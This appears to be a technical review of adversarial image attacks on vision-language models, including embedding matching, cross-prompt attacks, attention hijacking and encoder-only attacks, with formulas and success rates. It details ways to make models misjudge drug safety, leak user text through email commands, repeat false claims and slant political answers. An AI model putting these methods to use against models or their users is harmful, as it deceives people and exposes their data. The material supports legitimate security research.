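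A false perception can lead to bad advice. The researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. GPT 5.4, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Llama each said in all five attempts that it was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. This attack needed a much larger perturbation budget, 32/255, probably because the models could read the name on the box. In a shopping test, all the models preferred a well-known $440 watch to a $50 one until the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to match a Rolex. All of them then recommended the cheaper watch.

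Printed text also hindered attacks on screenshots of news articles. The researchers tried to make models misidentify the person in the photograph. Altering only the photograph failed on every model. Altering the entire screenshot, including the text, worked on some models, but not when the user asked what the article said about the person.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a limit that better optimisation cannot remove. They imagine an attacker who can replace the image the model receives with any other image. This attacker still couldn't make a model with access to current news name a living celebrity when a user asks "who died today?", because no image makes that an honest answer. An attacker who also writes the question has more options. In their example, readers see a headline about a billionaire's death, but the model receives a portrait of Elon Musk and is asked who this is. The model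 correctly names Musk, and readers take the answer as news of his death.

### Stronger matching: M-Attack-V2

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the optimisation in an earlier method, M-Attack, and tested the result on newer models. M-Attack compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target image at each step. A perturbation that works in many crops should depend less on exactly how a model processes the image.

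In M-Attack, the gradients from successive crops had almost nothing in common, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Most modern vision encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch and therefore the whole pattern of gradients. As a result, much of each step undoes the previous one or fails to build on it.

M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops before each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance σ², and the crop-specific errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average over K crops has a variance of at most

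σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρ·σ².

With ten crops, the variance falls from σ² to 0.1σ² if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.28σ² if their correlation is 0.2, so adding more crops brings diminishing returns. The method also uses two images similar to the target as extra targets, carries over gradients from earlier steps, and uses four CLIP encoders with different patch sizes because transfer between patch sizes is especially hard.

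The main test used 100 image pairs and a budget of 16/255, twice that of the Laundering study. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each answer conveyed the content of the target image. A stricter measure required the answer to match every keyword people had assigned to the target.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
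| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that the model usually describes something like the target but often gets details wrong. An approximate match may be enough to make a product look expensive, but not to pass off one document as another.

Adding two more public models to the surrogates raised success on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to 73% and 75%, so the success rates with the original surrogates were not a ceiling. With perturbations limited to 8/255, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded in 44% to 51% of trials on the three GPT-6 models tested, and at 4/255 it succeeded in no more than 20%. These figures are somewhat noisy. In other experiments by Zhao and colleagues, apparently with the same settings, success on GPT-6 Astra was 68% and 69% instead of 60%. The 20-point improvement over M-Attack is larger than that variation, but a five-point difference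 between methods would be hard to interpret.

### Learning from queries

An attacker who can send images to the target might do without a surrogate by estimating the gradient. The attacker adds a little random noise η to the current image and checks whether the loss rises or falls:

estimated gradient = [ Loss(x′ + η) − Loss(x′) ] / ‖η‖ × η/‖η‖

The attacker moves the image in the direction of the noise if the noise lowers the loss, and in the opposite direction otherwise. Each comparison gives the slope in only one direction, and a 224 by 224 image has about 150,000 dimensions. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.0026 with the true gradient. The attacker therefore needs many queries to learn what a white-box attacker gets from a single backward pass.

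Fang, Fang and Wang, in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, use this estimate to compute one perturbation meant to work on many images. They report overall success rates of 85% to 90% on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, all open models. But unaltered inputs scored 34% to 47% by the same measure, so the attack adds roughly 40 to 55 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues' work is weak evidence that an attacker can succeed with only a product's text output. They state that their attacker can't see the model's confidence scores, but their formula uses the cross-entropy loss, which requires the probability of the target answer. Someone who sees only text would have to estimate this probability by repeating the query many times. If the target answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, it would appear about once in a billion replies, and the attacker couldn't detect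 small improvements. The attack also alters the embedding of the user's text, which nobody can do by typing. The researchers report success rates of 38% on GPT-4o, 41% on Gemini 2.0 and 50% on Claude 3.5, but they computed those examples on LLaVA, so the rates measure how well the examples transfer, not whether an attack using queries works.

More simply, an attacker can use queries to test finished images. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can try several originals and targets through a private account and publish only an image that works. In their celebrity experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the target for 22.2% of the images. With five independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed about 71% of the time. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, but the average success rate still understates the chance that an attacker who tries several images will find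 one that works.

### Where transfer failed

The results are very different for images meant to dictate an answer. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey and colleagues had 0% success on a model they hadn't used to compute the image, even when they computed it on two surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, then ran a much larger study to look for jailbreak images that transfer across models.

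"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" tested more than 40 open models, including 18 built for the study, to compare models that shared a vision encoder, a language model, both or neither. Each image was optimized on pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, with no limit on the perturbation. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimized on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. Grey-box access to one of these parts therefore gives an attacker little help with this kind of attack.

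Optimising one image against eight models at once didn't help either. For each of three such groups, the image jailbroke all eight models, including on requests held out from the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group. The attack transferred only when the eight surrogates were near-copies of the target, each differing from it in about one detail of training. The image then worked almost as well on the target as on the surrogates. The exception was again the model with the differently trained connector.

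One suggested explanation for why an image optimised against eight models can fail on a ninth is that images may offer too much freedom. A text attack with 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000. The optimisation can therefore find an image that suits the eight models without relying on anything they share with the ninth. Attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one, which fits this explanation.

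Results also depend on how researchers define success. Niu and colleagues reported jailbreak images that transferred between models, but they counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal as a success, so nonsense could count. Schaeffer and colleagues later sent the request from that paper's published example without any image, and the model gave almost the same harmful answer.

### Does perception transfer better than instruction?

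Zhang and colleagues believe that attacks on what a model sees transfer to other models because different models represent the content of images in similar ways, while attacks that instruct a model what to say transfer less well because they depend on details of each model.

Gupta and colleagues explain mathematically why an attack on one network's internal vector can fail on another network that computes the same function. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x). A second network uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two networks always give the same output for the same input, and an attack that changes x affects both equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the first output changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). When Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best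 attack on the first network keeps only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect when applied to the second. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the change is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

The theory predicts that attacks on a model's inputs should transfer. Gupta and colleagues argue that this doesn't extend to pixels, because the language model receives an image as a set of vectors from the connector, and every model has its own connector. They found that the connectors' output vectors weren't similar for any pair of models they compared. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. Text attacks computed on two of their models also worked on some of the other 14, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

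Embedding matching probably succeeds, even though its images also pass through an unfamiliar connector, because developers train every connector to pass on what a picture shows. If the encoder's output resembles its output for a picture of a Rolex, each connector should turn it into something that its own language model treats as a Rolex. Connectors aren't trained to preserve an odd pattern that happened to make one language model comply with harmful requests.

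Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and matched it to the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words, which is a visible sign of shared content. This result also blurs the distinction between changing what a model sees and giving it instructions. An image that matches "fake news" may work partly because the models detect something like those words in it, which is close to giving them a written verdict.

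Some of the gap in success may come from the methods rather than the goals. The successful studies matched embeddings, used random crops or other transformations, and accepted any answer with roughly the right content. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised whole answers, required output that was both harmful and useful, and say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks.

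Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of method can greatly affect an attack's success rate. They also tested AttackVLM, an older technique that matches embeddings on a single CLIP encoder. With the same budget of 16/255, it succeeded in at most 3% of trials on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 60% to 97%. An attack that changes what the model sees therefore does not always transfer. The GameStop images, which dictated an answer, worked on two fine-tuned models, so instructions can transfer when the models are closely related.

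The explanation fits the evidence well, but a direct test would keep the surrogates, transformations and perturbation budget the same and change only the attacker's goal. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transferable jailbreak images despite serious effort, but they don't claim that such images are impossible. A developer who keeps a model's weights private has some reason to expect that attacks that dictate the model's answer will be hard to transfer, but much less reason to expect this of attacks that make the model misperceive the image.

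## Attacking without knowing the user's question

A third party who plants an altered image doesn't write the user's prompt, but may be able to guess some or all of it.

### Levels of prompt knowledge

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two settings. In the known-user-query setting, the attacker knows the exact wording of the user's query, or only its meaning, while preparing the attack. In the unknown-user-query setting, the attacker knows neither.

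An attacker might know the exact wording if software writes the prompt. For example, a service that captions uploaded photographs may send the same instruction every time. When users write their own questions about a photograph of a mushroom, the attacker can guess that many will ask whether it is edible, but not how they will phrase the question. With a holiday landscape, even the topic is hard to guess. Having the model's weights doesn't help, because they contain neither the user's question nor any instructions that an app's developer puts in front of it.

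Ling and colleagues concentrate on the unknown setting because people often give assistants private voice commands that outsiders can't observe. Their attack puts printed instructions on signs, posters and bags where a camera will see them, so it needs no gradients and has no perturbation budget. Its objective applies to altered pixels too. For an altered image x′, the attacker wants to

maximise E_(q ~ P) [ Score( M(x′, q), target ) ]

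where P is the distribution of prompts that users might send, E is the average over that distribution, and the score measures how well the answer achieves the attacker's goal. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attacker has to work with a sample of prompts. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the question therefore makes an assumption about it by choosing the sample.

### Behaviour Matching: many ordinary instructions

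For the Behaviour Matching attack with one fixed answer, Bailey and colleagues summed the loss over Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions that an OpenAI language model had generated. The 99% success rate at a budget of 8/255 was measured on 1,000 held-out instructions, so the image worked on prompts it had not been optimised on.

With 1,000 trials, chance would rarely move a rate of 99% by more than a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether the test prompts resemble those of real users. The training and held-out instructions both came from Alpaca, where most instructions ask for a fact or a piece of writing, while people who upload a photograph often ask about it. If such questions affect the model differently, the success rate for real users could be lower.

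### Why two prompts can need a larger budget

An attacker may need larger pixel changes to make the same image work for a second prompt. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the attacker can change them by x and y, each by at most ε in either direction. The model gives the target answer to prompt A if the score 3x − y is at least 1.5, and to prompt B if the score 3y − x is at least 1.5. Both scores are 0 for the original image.

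An attacker who cares only about prompt A does best by raising the first pixel and lowering the second as far as the budget allows. With x = ε and y = −ε, the score for A is 4ε, which reaches 1.5 when ε = 0.375. The same image gives prompt B a score of 3 × (−0.375) − 0.375 = −1.5. The attack on A therefore leaves B further from the target than the original image did.

To succeed on both prompts, the attacker has to meet both conditions at once. Adding them together gives

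(3x − y) + (3y − x) = 2x + 2y ≥ 3, so x + y ≥ 1.5.

Since neither change can exceed ε, their sum can't exceed 2ε, so ε must be at least 0.75. That is also enough, because x = y = 0.75 gives both prompts a score of exactly 1.5. The required budget doubles because raising the second pixel increases B's score but lowers A's, and raising the first does the opposite. When both pixels rise by ε, each prompt scores 2ε instead of the 4ε it could reach if it were the only prompt.

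With a budget of 0.5, the attacker could succeed on either prompt but not both. An attacker who weighted the two prompts equally would choose x = y = 0.5, score 1.0 on each and fail on both. Adding prompts can therefore reduce success when the budget is fixed.

If the score for a held-out prompt C is a weighted average of the scores for A and B, any image that reaches 1.5 on both A and B also reaches 1.5 on C. The image x = y = 0.75 may fail on a prompt unlike either of them. For example, if prompt D needs 3x − 5y to reach 1.5, this image scores −1.5. This suggests that an attacker should choose training prompts varied enough that the prompts users send fall between them.

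Real models are nonlinear, and an image has many thousands of pixel values. If the model's answer to prompt A depended only on x and its answer to prompt B only on y, the second prompt would need no extra budget. Measuring how much real prompts conflict requires experiments.

### CroPA: training against harder prompts

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, computed attack images using 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 prompts and measured their success on a range of other prompts. Using five prompts instead of one raised success considerably, but using more than ten added little.

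Their method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), makes the prompts harder instead of more numerous. It solves a min-max problem:

min over δ, max over η: Loss( M(x + δ, q + η), target ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation to the image, and η is a change to the prompt's embedding vectors. The attacker picks a training prompt at random and moves the pixels a small step to lower the loss. After a set number of these steps, the attacker also moves the prompt's vectors one step to raise the loss. The next image steps must then lower the loss on a prompt that makes the target output less likely. After the optimisation, the attacker discards η, and the test uses ordinary text.

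The idea is that if an image works on a deliberately difficult version of a prompt, it should also work on the easier versions people type. When Luo and colleagues updated the prompt as often as the image, large prompt steps could stop the optimisation from converging. Updating the prompt less often made the method more tolerant of large steps.

The main CroPA experiments used ten training prompts, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and the target answer "unknown". A trial succeeded only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the work using the published code. The table gives success rates on OpenFlamingo for four kinds of prompt.

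| Kind of prompt | One training prompt | Ten training prompts | CroPA | CroPA, repeated by Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that suit any image | 24% | 67% | 92% | 97% |
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% | 42% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% | 77% |

CroPA's advantage over ten ordinary prompts is large for general questions but only a few percentage points for classification and captioning in the original study. The target text also affects success, so a rate measured with one target is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with another. In the original experiments, CroPA's average success ranged from 55% for "not sure" to 87% for "metaphor", and neither the target's length nor its frequency explained the difference. Mittal and colleagues had almost no success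 (0.1%) in making the model answer captioning prompts with "not sure".

Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the range of prompt vectors that the attack covers. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions, and CroPA's modified prompts spread over a wider area than the original prompts and a second set of ordinary prompts combined. Each modified vector was still closer to its original token than to any other, so the method seems to explore the space around tokens, which typed prompts can't reach. The plot is weak evidence for this explanation because the plotting method, t-SNE, doesn't preserve areas or large distances. The evidence that CroPA works is much stronger, since it comes from the success rates.

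Mittal and colleagues confirmed the main claims, including that the simpler method remains less effective even with extra prompts. They used the original code, so they tested the results more than the implementation. They also found that success on individual kinds of prompt fluctuated during optimisation even as the average rose. Attacking 50 images took more than six hours on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

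They then proposed a better starting point for the optimisation. They had an image generator draw the target text's meaning, and first altered the photograph so that the vision encoder gave it similar features to the drawing. They report that this raised CroPA's average success on BLIP-2, another open model, from 80% to 92%. However, for two of the five target texts, the BLIP-2 figures for ordinary CroPA match those for OpenFlamingo to four decimal places, so part of the comparison may mix results from two models.

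Different groups also disagree about which method is best. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that when an attack fails, the model's internal predictions still favour what the original picture shows (*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*). Their Contextual Injection Attack (CIA) therefore uses a loss that rewards the target word at the positions of the visual tokens and the prompt, as well as in the answer. With "bomb" as the target on BLIP-2 and a budget of 16/255, they report success rates of 94% for CIA and 71% for CroPA. Mittal and colleagues report 42% for CIA and 84% for CroPA with the same target, model and budget. A difference this large probably comes from the set-up or scoring, and each group was comparing the rival method with one it had built or extended.

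### Attention Hijacking: how success falls with distance

In their work on Attention Hijacking, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how well an attack holds up as the user's question moves away from the one the attacker expected, which a single success rate on held-out prompts doesn't show. They computed each image for one question and tested it on that question, on five rewordings by GPT-4o, and on five questions written for other pictures. The budget, the five target answers and the exact-match rule were the same as in their comparison of PGD and VMA. The table shows average success on the VLGuard dataset.

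| Model | Attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | PGD | 96.4% | 83.1% | 29.6% |
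| DeepSeek-VL | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% |

On InternVL-2.5, rewording the question defeated about two thirds of the PGD attacks that would otherwise have worked, so knowing only the topic helped an attacker much less than knowing the exact words. On DeepSeek-VL, however, most of the attacks still worked after rewording.

Success on the original question also predicted success on other questions poorly. VMA, the attack that uses Adam's momentum, had a 98.8% success rate on LLaVA-1.5 with the original question but only 8.6% with unrelated ones, compared with 23.8% for PGD. VMA did worse than PGD on unrelated questions with all four models. A perturbation fitted very closely to one prompt may depend on details that disappear when the prompt changes.

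The five targets were answers such as "None." and "Sorry, I cannot assist with it.", which could follow almost any question, so they might transfer more easily than an advertisement or a false claim. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried strings of random words on InternVL-2.5. Success on the original question stayed above 90% for strings of up to 60 words and fell for longer ones. It fell faster on unrelated questions.

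### The attention term

When a language model produces a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to one and determine how much each earlier token contributes to the result. During ordinary PGD attacks on InternVL-2.5, some heads in the middle layers gradually shifted weight from the question to the image. This shift persisted when the attack carried over to a new question, but not when the attack failed.

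Attention Hijacking adds a term to the loss that rewards this shift directly. For a given head and target token, let A_img be the average weight on an image token and A_txt the average weight on a token of the question. The extra loss is

Σ max( 0, r − A_img / (A_txt + τ) )²

where the sum runs over the target tokens and the selected heads, r is the desired ratio and τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The researchers set r to 1.5 and applied the term to 40% of the heads in every layer.

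Suppose there are 256 image tokens with an average weight of 0.002 and 10 question tokens with an average weight of 0.004. The ratio is 0.5, so this head adds (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1 to the loss. If the image average rises to 0.003 and the question average falls to 0.002, the ratio reaches 1.5 and the head adds nothing. The attacker can then use the perturbation budget for the target answer and other heads. The ratio starts at only 0.5, even though the image tokens have more total weight (0.512 against 0.04), because the formula compares averages per token.

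Wang, Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this should help. Let the margin be the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. If the margin is positive, a model that always picks the most probable token will pick the target. A new question changes the vectors at the question's positions, and these affect the answer in proportion to their attention weights. If the vectors have limited length and the model behaves almost linearly, then

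change in margin ≤ C × total attention on the question

for some constant C. Halving the attention on the question halves the most damage that new wording can do. The derivation covers only this direct route, however. Other tokens can take in information about the question in one layer and carry it to the answer in a later one, even if the answer itself pays the question little attention.

### Does attention cause the effect?

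Comparing successful and failed transfers shows only that attention and success are correlated. A new question might disrupt the attack for some other reason, and the change in attention might be a side effect.

The ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, is better evidence. It used InternVL-2.5, with a refusal as the target. Removing the attention term cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%, but success was still 100% on the original question and 90.7% on reworded questions. Success on unrelated questions also rose with the term's weight in the loss, from 23.4% at a weight of 0.001 to 88.8% at 0.01 and 99.6% at 1.

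These results show that adding the term causes the improvement, but not that it does so through attention. The term changes the whole image and could, for example, produce visual tokens that favour the target more strongly for any pattern of attention. Three alternative attention losses gave mixed results on unrelated questions. One that kept raising the ratio without a threshold succeeded in 93.3% of trials, and one that required a fixed difference between the two averages succeeded in 73.0%. A third was designed to move all attention to the image, which should be ideal if attention to the question is the whole problem, but it succeeded in only 20.0%. It also required the weight to be spread evenly over the image tokens, which may have made the optimisation too hard.

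A more direct test would keep the image fixed and change the model's attention weights while it generates an answer. If reducing the weights on the question made a failed PGD image succeed, and increasing them made a successful image fail, that would greatly strengthen the case that attention is the cause.

The attack also used two rewordings of the question during optimisation, but the number of prompts mattered less than in the CroPA experiments. Attention Hijacking optimised with the original question alone still reached 96.0% on unrelated questions. Plain PGD reached 12.2% with the extra questions, up from 1.2% without them. Using six questions instead of three lowered Attention Hijacking's success to about 92%, even on the original question. The researchers attribute this to a harder optimisation problem, which is consistent with the two-pixel example, where one image had to meet conflicting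 requirements.

### Attacking only the vision encoder

An attacker can also work without knowing the question by optimizing the image against the vision encoder alone. In LLaVA and similar designs, the encoder processes the image without seeing the prompt, so its output is the same whatever the user asks. The embedding-matching attacks on closed models take this approach with a surrogate encoder, but an attacker who has the victim's own encoder can use it directly.

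Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, do this for an untargeted attack. If g(x) is the encoder's output for the original image, they look for

the x′ that minimises cos( g(x′), g(x) )

within the perturbation budget. The formula contains no prompt, no correct answer and no target. The attacker needs the encoder but not the rest of the model, which makes this a grey-box attack.

How well the attack works depends on which of CLIP's outputs it targets. CLIP produces a vector for each patch of the image and one class token that summarises the whole image. Vision-language models typically read the patch vectors, so Mei and colleagues attack those. On LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 4/255, attacking the patch vectors reduced a standard captioning score from 115.5 to 7.1, while attacking only the class token reduced it to 25.5.

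They also prove that the damage must reach the language model if the connector is a single matrix W. If the attack changes the encoder's output by ΔZ, then

‖ΔZ·W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) × ‖ΔZ‖

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can shrink a vector. For LLaVA-1.5 they measured it at about 0.6, so at least 60% of the size of the change gets through. This guarantees that the language model receives different visual tokens, but not that it gives a different answer.

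In practice, the attacks usually made the answers much worse. Across OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA, a budget of 4/255 reduced the average captioning score on the COCO dataset by 94.5%. Accuracy fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, which has questions about text in pictures, and by 45.2% on the more general questions in VQAv2, from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues found that the models attended more to the prompt when answering questions than when writing captions. A model can also guess some answers, such as yes or no, without seeing the picture.

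For comparison, they tried white-box attacks computed for captioning on question answering, and vice versa. The attacks did much less damage on the task they weren't computed for. This is the same weakness Wang, Liu and colleagues found in PGD, although here the attacker only wanted a wrong answer.

### What the attacker gives up

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested targeted and untargeted encoder-only attacks. In the targeted attacks, they paired 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen target photographs and altered each original to bring the encoder's output closer to its output for the target. They then asked the vision-language model for a one-sentence description, and another language model judged whether it matched the target. An untargeted attack succeeded if the description differed in meaning from the description of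 the original.

| Model | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% |

These rates are for a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The random pairs make the targeted task difficult, since the attacker may have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Raising the budget to 0.20 increased targeted success on Qwen2.5-VL to 25.0% but did not increase it on Phi-3.5-Vision. Zini and colleagues tested only requests for a description. Leaving the prompt out of the loss keeps the attack from being tuned to any one question, but success can still vary between questions, as the gap between captioning and question answering in Mei and colleagues' results shows.

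Encoder-only attacks take little computation because the encoders in these four models contain between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds to make an image this way, whereas an attack through the full model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

As with embedding matching, the attacker gives up control over the wording of the model's answer. In one of Zini and colleagues' examples, Granite-Vision describes an altered photograph of a tank as showing an ambulance. That could be enough to spread a false impression, but it is of little use to an attacker who needs the model to output an exact web address or a correctly formed email command.

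An attacker might try to avoid needing a prompt by giving the image the same vectors as a written instruction. Bailey and colleagues tried this informally and, like an earlier group, could not bring the vectors close enough to affect the model's behaviour. They attribute the failure to the modality gap, the tendency of image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of the space. Behaviour Matching, CroPA and Attention Hijacking get the model to produce exact wording by computing gradients through the language model, which requires the attacker to supply a prompt.

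## Making the answer fit a question the attacker has not seen

An image that draws the same reply to every question can score well in tests, but a user would soon notice something wrong. The Attention Hijacking images of Wang and colleagues can make a model answer "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" whatever the question. A user might accept one such refusal, but probably not five in a row about a holiday photograph. An advertisement or a false claim is even more conspicuous, because it rarely answers the user's question. Schlarmann and Hein criticise earlier targeted attacks because either the planted reply also appears after unrelated prompts, or the attack works only if the user sends one specific prompt straight after uploading the image.

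To deceive an attentive user, the attacker needs a target that changes with the prompt. The optimisation problem allows this, since target(q) can differ for every q, but it is hard to specify target(q) for questions that nobody has written yet.

### Repeating the user's own words

The leak context attack in *Image Hijacks* has the simplest target of this kind:

target(q) = opening + q + closing

The opening and closing of the email command are fixed, and q is whatever the user typed. A short program can write this target for any prompt, so Bailey and colleagues could use all 52,000 of their training instructions without writing any answers by hand. Training can fit the image to the fixed parts, but q changes with each prompt, so the image has to make the model copy q from its context, which language models can already do.

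A trial succeeded if the command was correct to the character and the user's text appeared somewhere in the body of the email. Putting "Assistant:" in front of the user's text was therefore allowed, but slightly changing the name of the command counted as a failure because software would reject it. Under the same constraint, this attack never did better than the attack with one constant sentence and usually did worse. Bailey and colleagues attribute the gap to having to reproduce a template exactly and also fill it in correctly.

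The method works with more than one template and picture. The attack was repeated on five random photographs, each with its own template of four random dictionary words around the user's text. The average success rate was 90% at a budget of 32/255.

### Prompt Matching

A copying rule is easy to write down, but a consistent lie isn't. For the claim that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, Bailey and colleagues therefore used Prompt Matching, in which the target is the model's own output under a written instruction:

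target(q) = M(I, p + q)

Here I is an ordinary image, p is the instruction, and p + q is the instruction followed by the user's prompt. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that makes the output without the instruction, M(x′, q), match M(I, p + q).

The target is the full set of probabilities at each position, not just the resulting text. The loss becomes

Loss = − Σ_t Σ_v P_t(v) · ln p_t(v)

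where P_t(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at position t under the written instruction, and p_t(v) is its probability with the altered image. If P_t gives all its weight to one token, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The full probabilities matter because most training prompts have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. When asked for the capital of the United States, the model answers "Washington" with or without the instruction, but the probabilities behind that answer may still differ. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "Rome" as the first word from 0.0001 to 0.004. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is p(v) − P(v), where p is the model's current probability and P is the target, and the attacker moves against the gradient. With full probabilities as the target, the gradient for "Rome" is 0.0001 − 0.004 = −0.0039, so the attack pushes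 the probability of "Rome" up, as the instruction did. With the text "Washington" as the target, P(Rome) is zero and the gradient is +0.0001, so the attack pushes it slightly down. The attacker could sample many answers instead of taking the most probable one, but "Rome" would appear only about once in 250 samples.

Bailey and colleagues compare this with knowledge distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output probabilities. The trained model often learns much more from each example this way than it would from the answers alone. The method needs probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which an attacker with the weights can compute but a chat window doesn't show.

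They added 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence, in ten wordings, to the 52,000 ordinary instructions. These requests presumably gave a stronger signal, because with the written instruction in place, the previous sentence was the claim about the tower. They then asked 20 new questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands, and judged the replies by hand. The written instruction worked on all 20 questions, and an ordinary image worked on none. An altered image with no limit on the perturbation worked on 17, but one limited to 8/255 worked on one.

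With the best images, the model also gave answers consistent with the false claim to related questions. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber. A prompt-dependent lie can therefore generalise to questions outside the training set, although this evidence comes from images whose appearance was not constrained.

### Slanted answers that stay on topic

Prompt Matching can't make a model do anything it wouldn't do under a written instruction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, avoid this limit by taking the target answers from a stronger model. They aim to change the slant of an answer while the model still answers the question. In one example, a user asks how a sharp fall on a share-price chart could affect investors' confidence. LLaVA describes the fall as an opportunity to buy at a lower price when given one altered version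 of the chart, and warns of instability at the company when given another.

They call the hidden signal a meta-instruction and set two conditions for success. The output must have the property the attacker chose, such as a positive tone, and must appropriately answer the question about the image. The attacker doesn't know the exact question but assumes it will be about the image.

For each of 15 photographs, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 models generate 100 questions about what the picture showed and answer each one with the desired slant. If fewer than 80% of the answers had the slant, they generated a new set. They used 40 question-answer pairs to compute the image with PGD and the other 60 to test it. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the budget in most of the Laundering study's experiments.

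The table covers seven of the twelve tested properties. Each cell lists the success rates for the clean image, the clean image with a written instruction, and the altered image, in that order.

| Property of the answer | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44% | 13 / 68 / 41% | 11 / 36 / 43% |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33% | 3 / 25 / 5% | 26 / 2 / 18% |
| In Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80% | 0 / 1 / 21% | 0 / 1 / 37% |
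| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45% | 0 / 27 / 18% | 0 / 13 / 27% |
| Democratic bias | 0 / 15 / 38% | 0 / 37 / 15% | 0 / 10 / 37% |
| Promotes an investment | 0 / 36 / 51% | 0 / 9 / 33% | 0 / 1 / 49% |
| Contains a given web address | 0 / 11 / 22% | 0 / 9 / 25% | 0 / 1 / 31% |

Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the images as comparable to written instructions for all twelve properties. The altered images barely made LLaVA's answers more negative, and InstructBLIP answered negatively less often with the altered image than with the clean one. Two of the properties not shown, English and formal language, were already present in at least 94% of answers to clean images, so success on them is weak evidence that the attack works. The political results are more worrying because the models never showed such a bias with clean images.

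Sometimes the image worked much better than the written instruction. LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when told to, but did so in 21% of trials with the altered image. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities that the underlying language model still had, and that the image restored them. The comparison isn't quite even, because they optimised each image for 2,000 steps but used one fixed wording for each written instruction. A better wording might have worked more often.

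A ChatGPT model rated about 96% of the answers as relevant to the picture and the question, but none of the answers to jailbreak images. Zhang and colleagues measured slant and relevance separately, so they don't report how often an answer met both conditions. But if 44% of answers are positive and 96% are relevant, at least 40% must be both. A relevant answer can still be false, and the model wasn't asked to check whether the answers were true.

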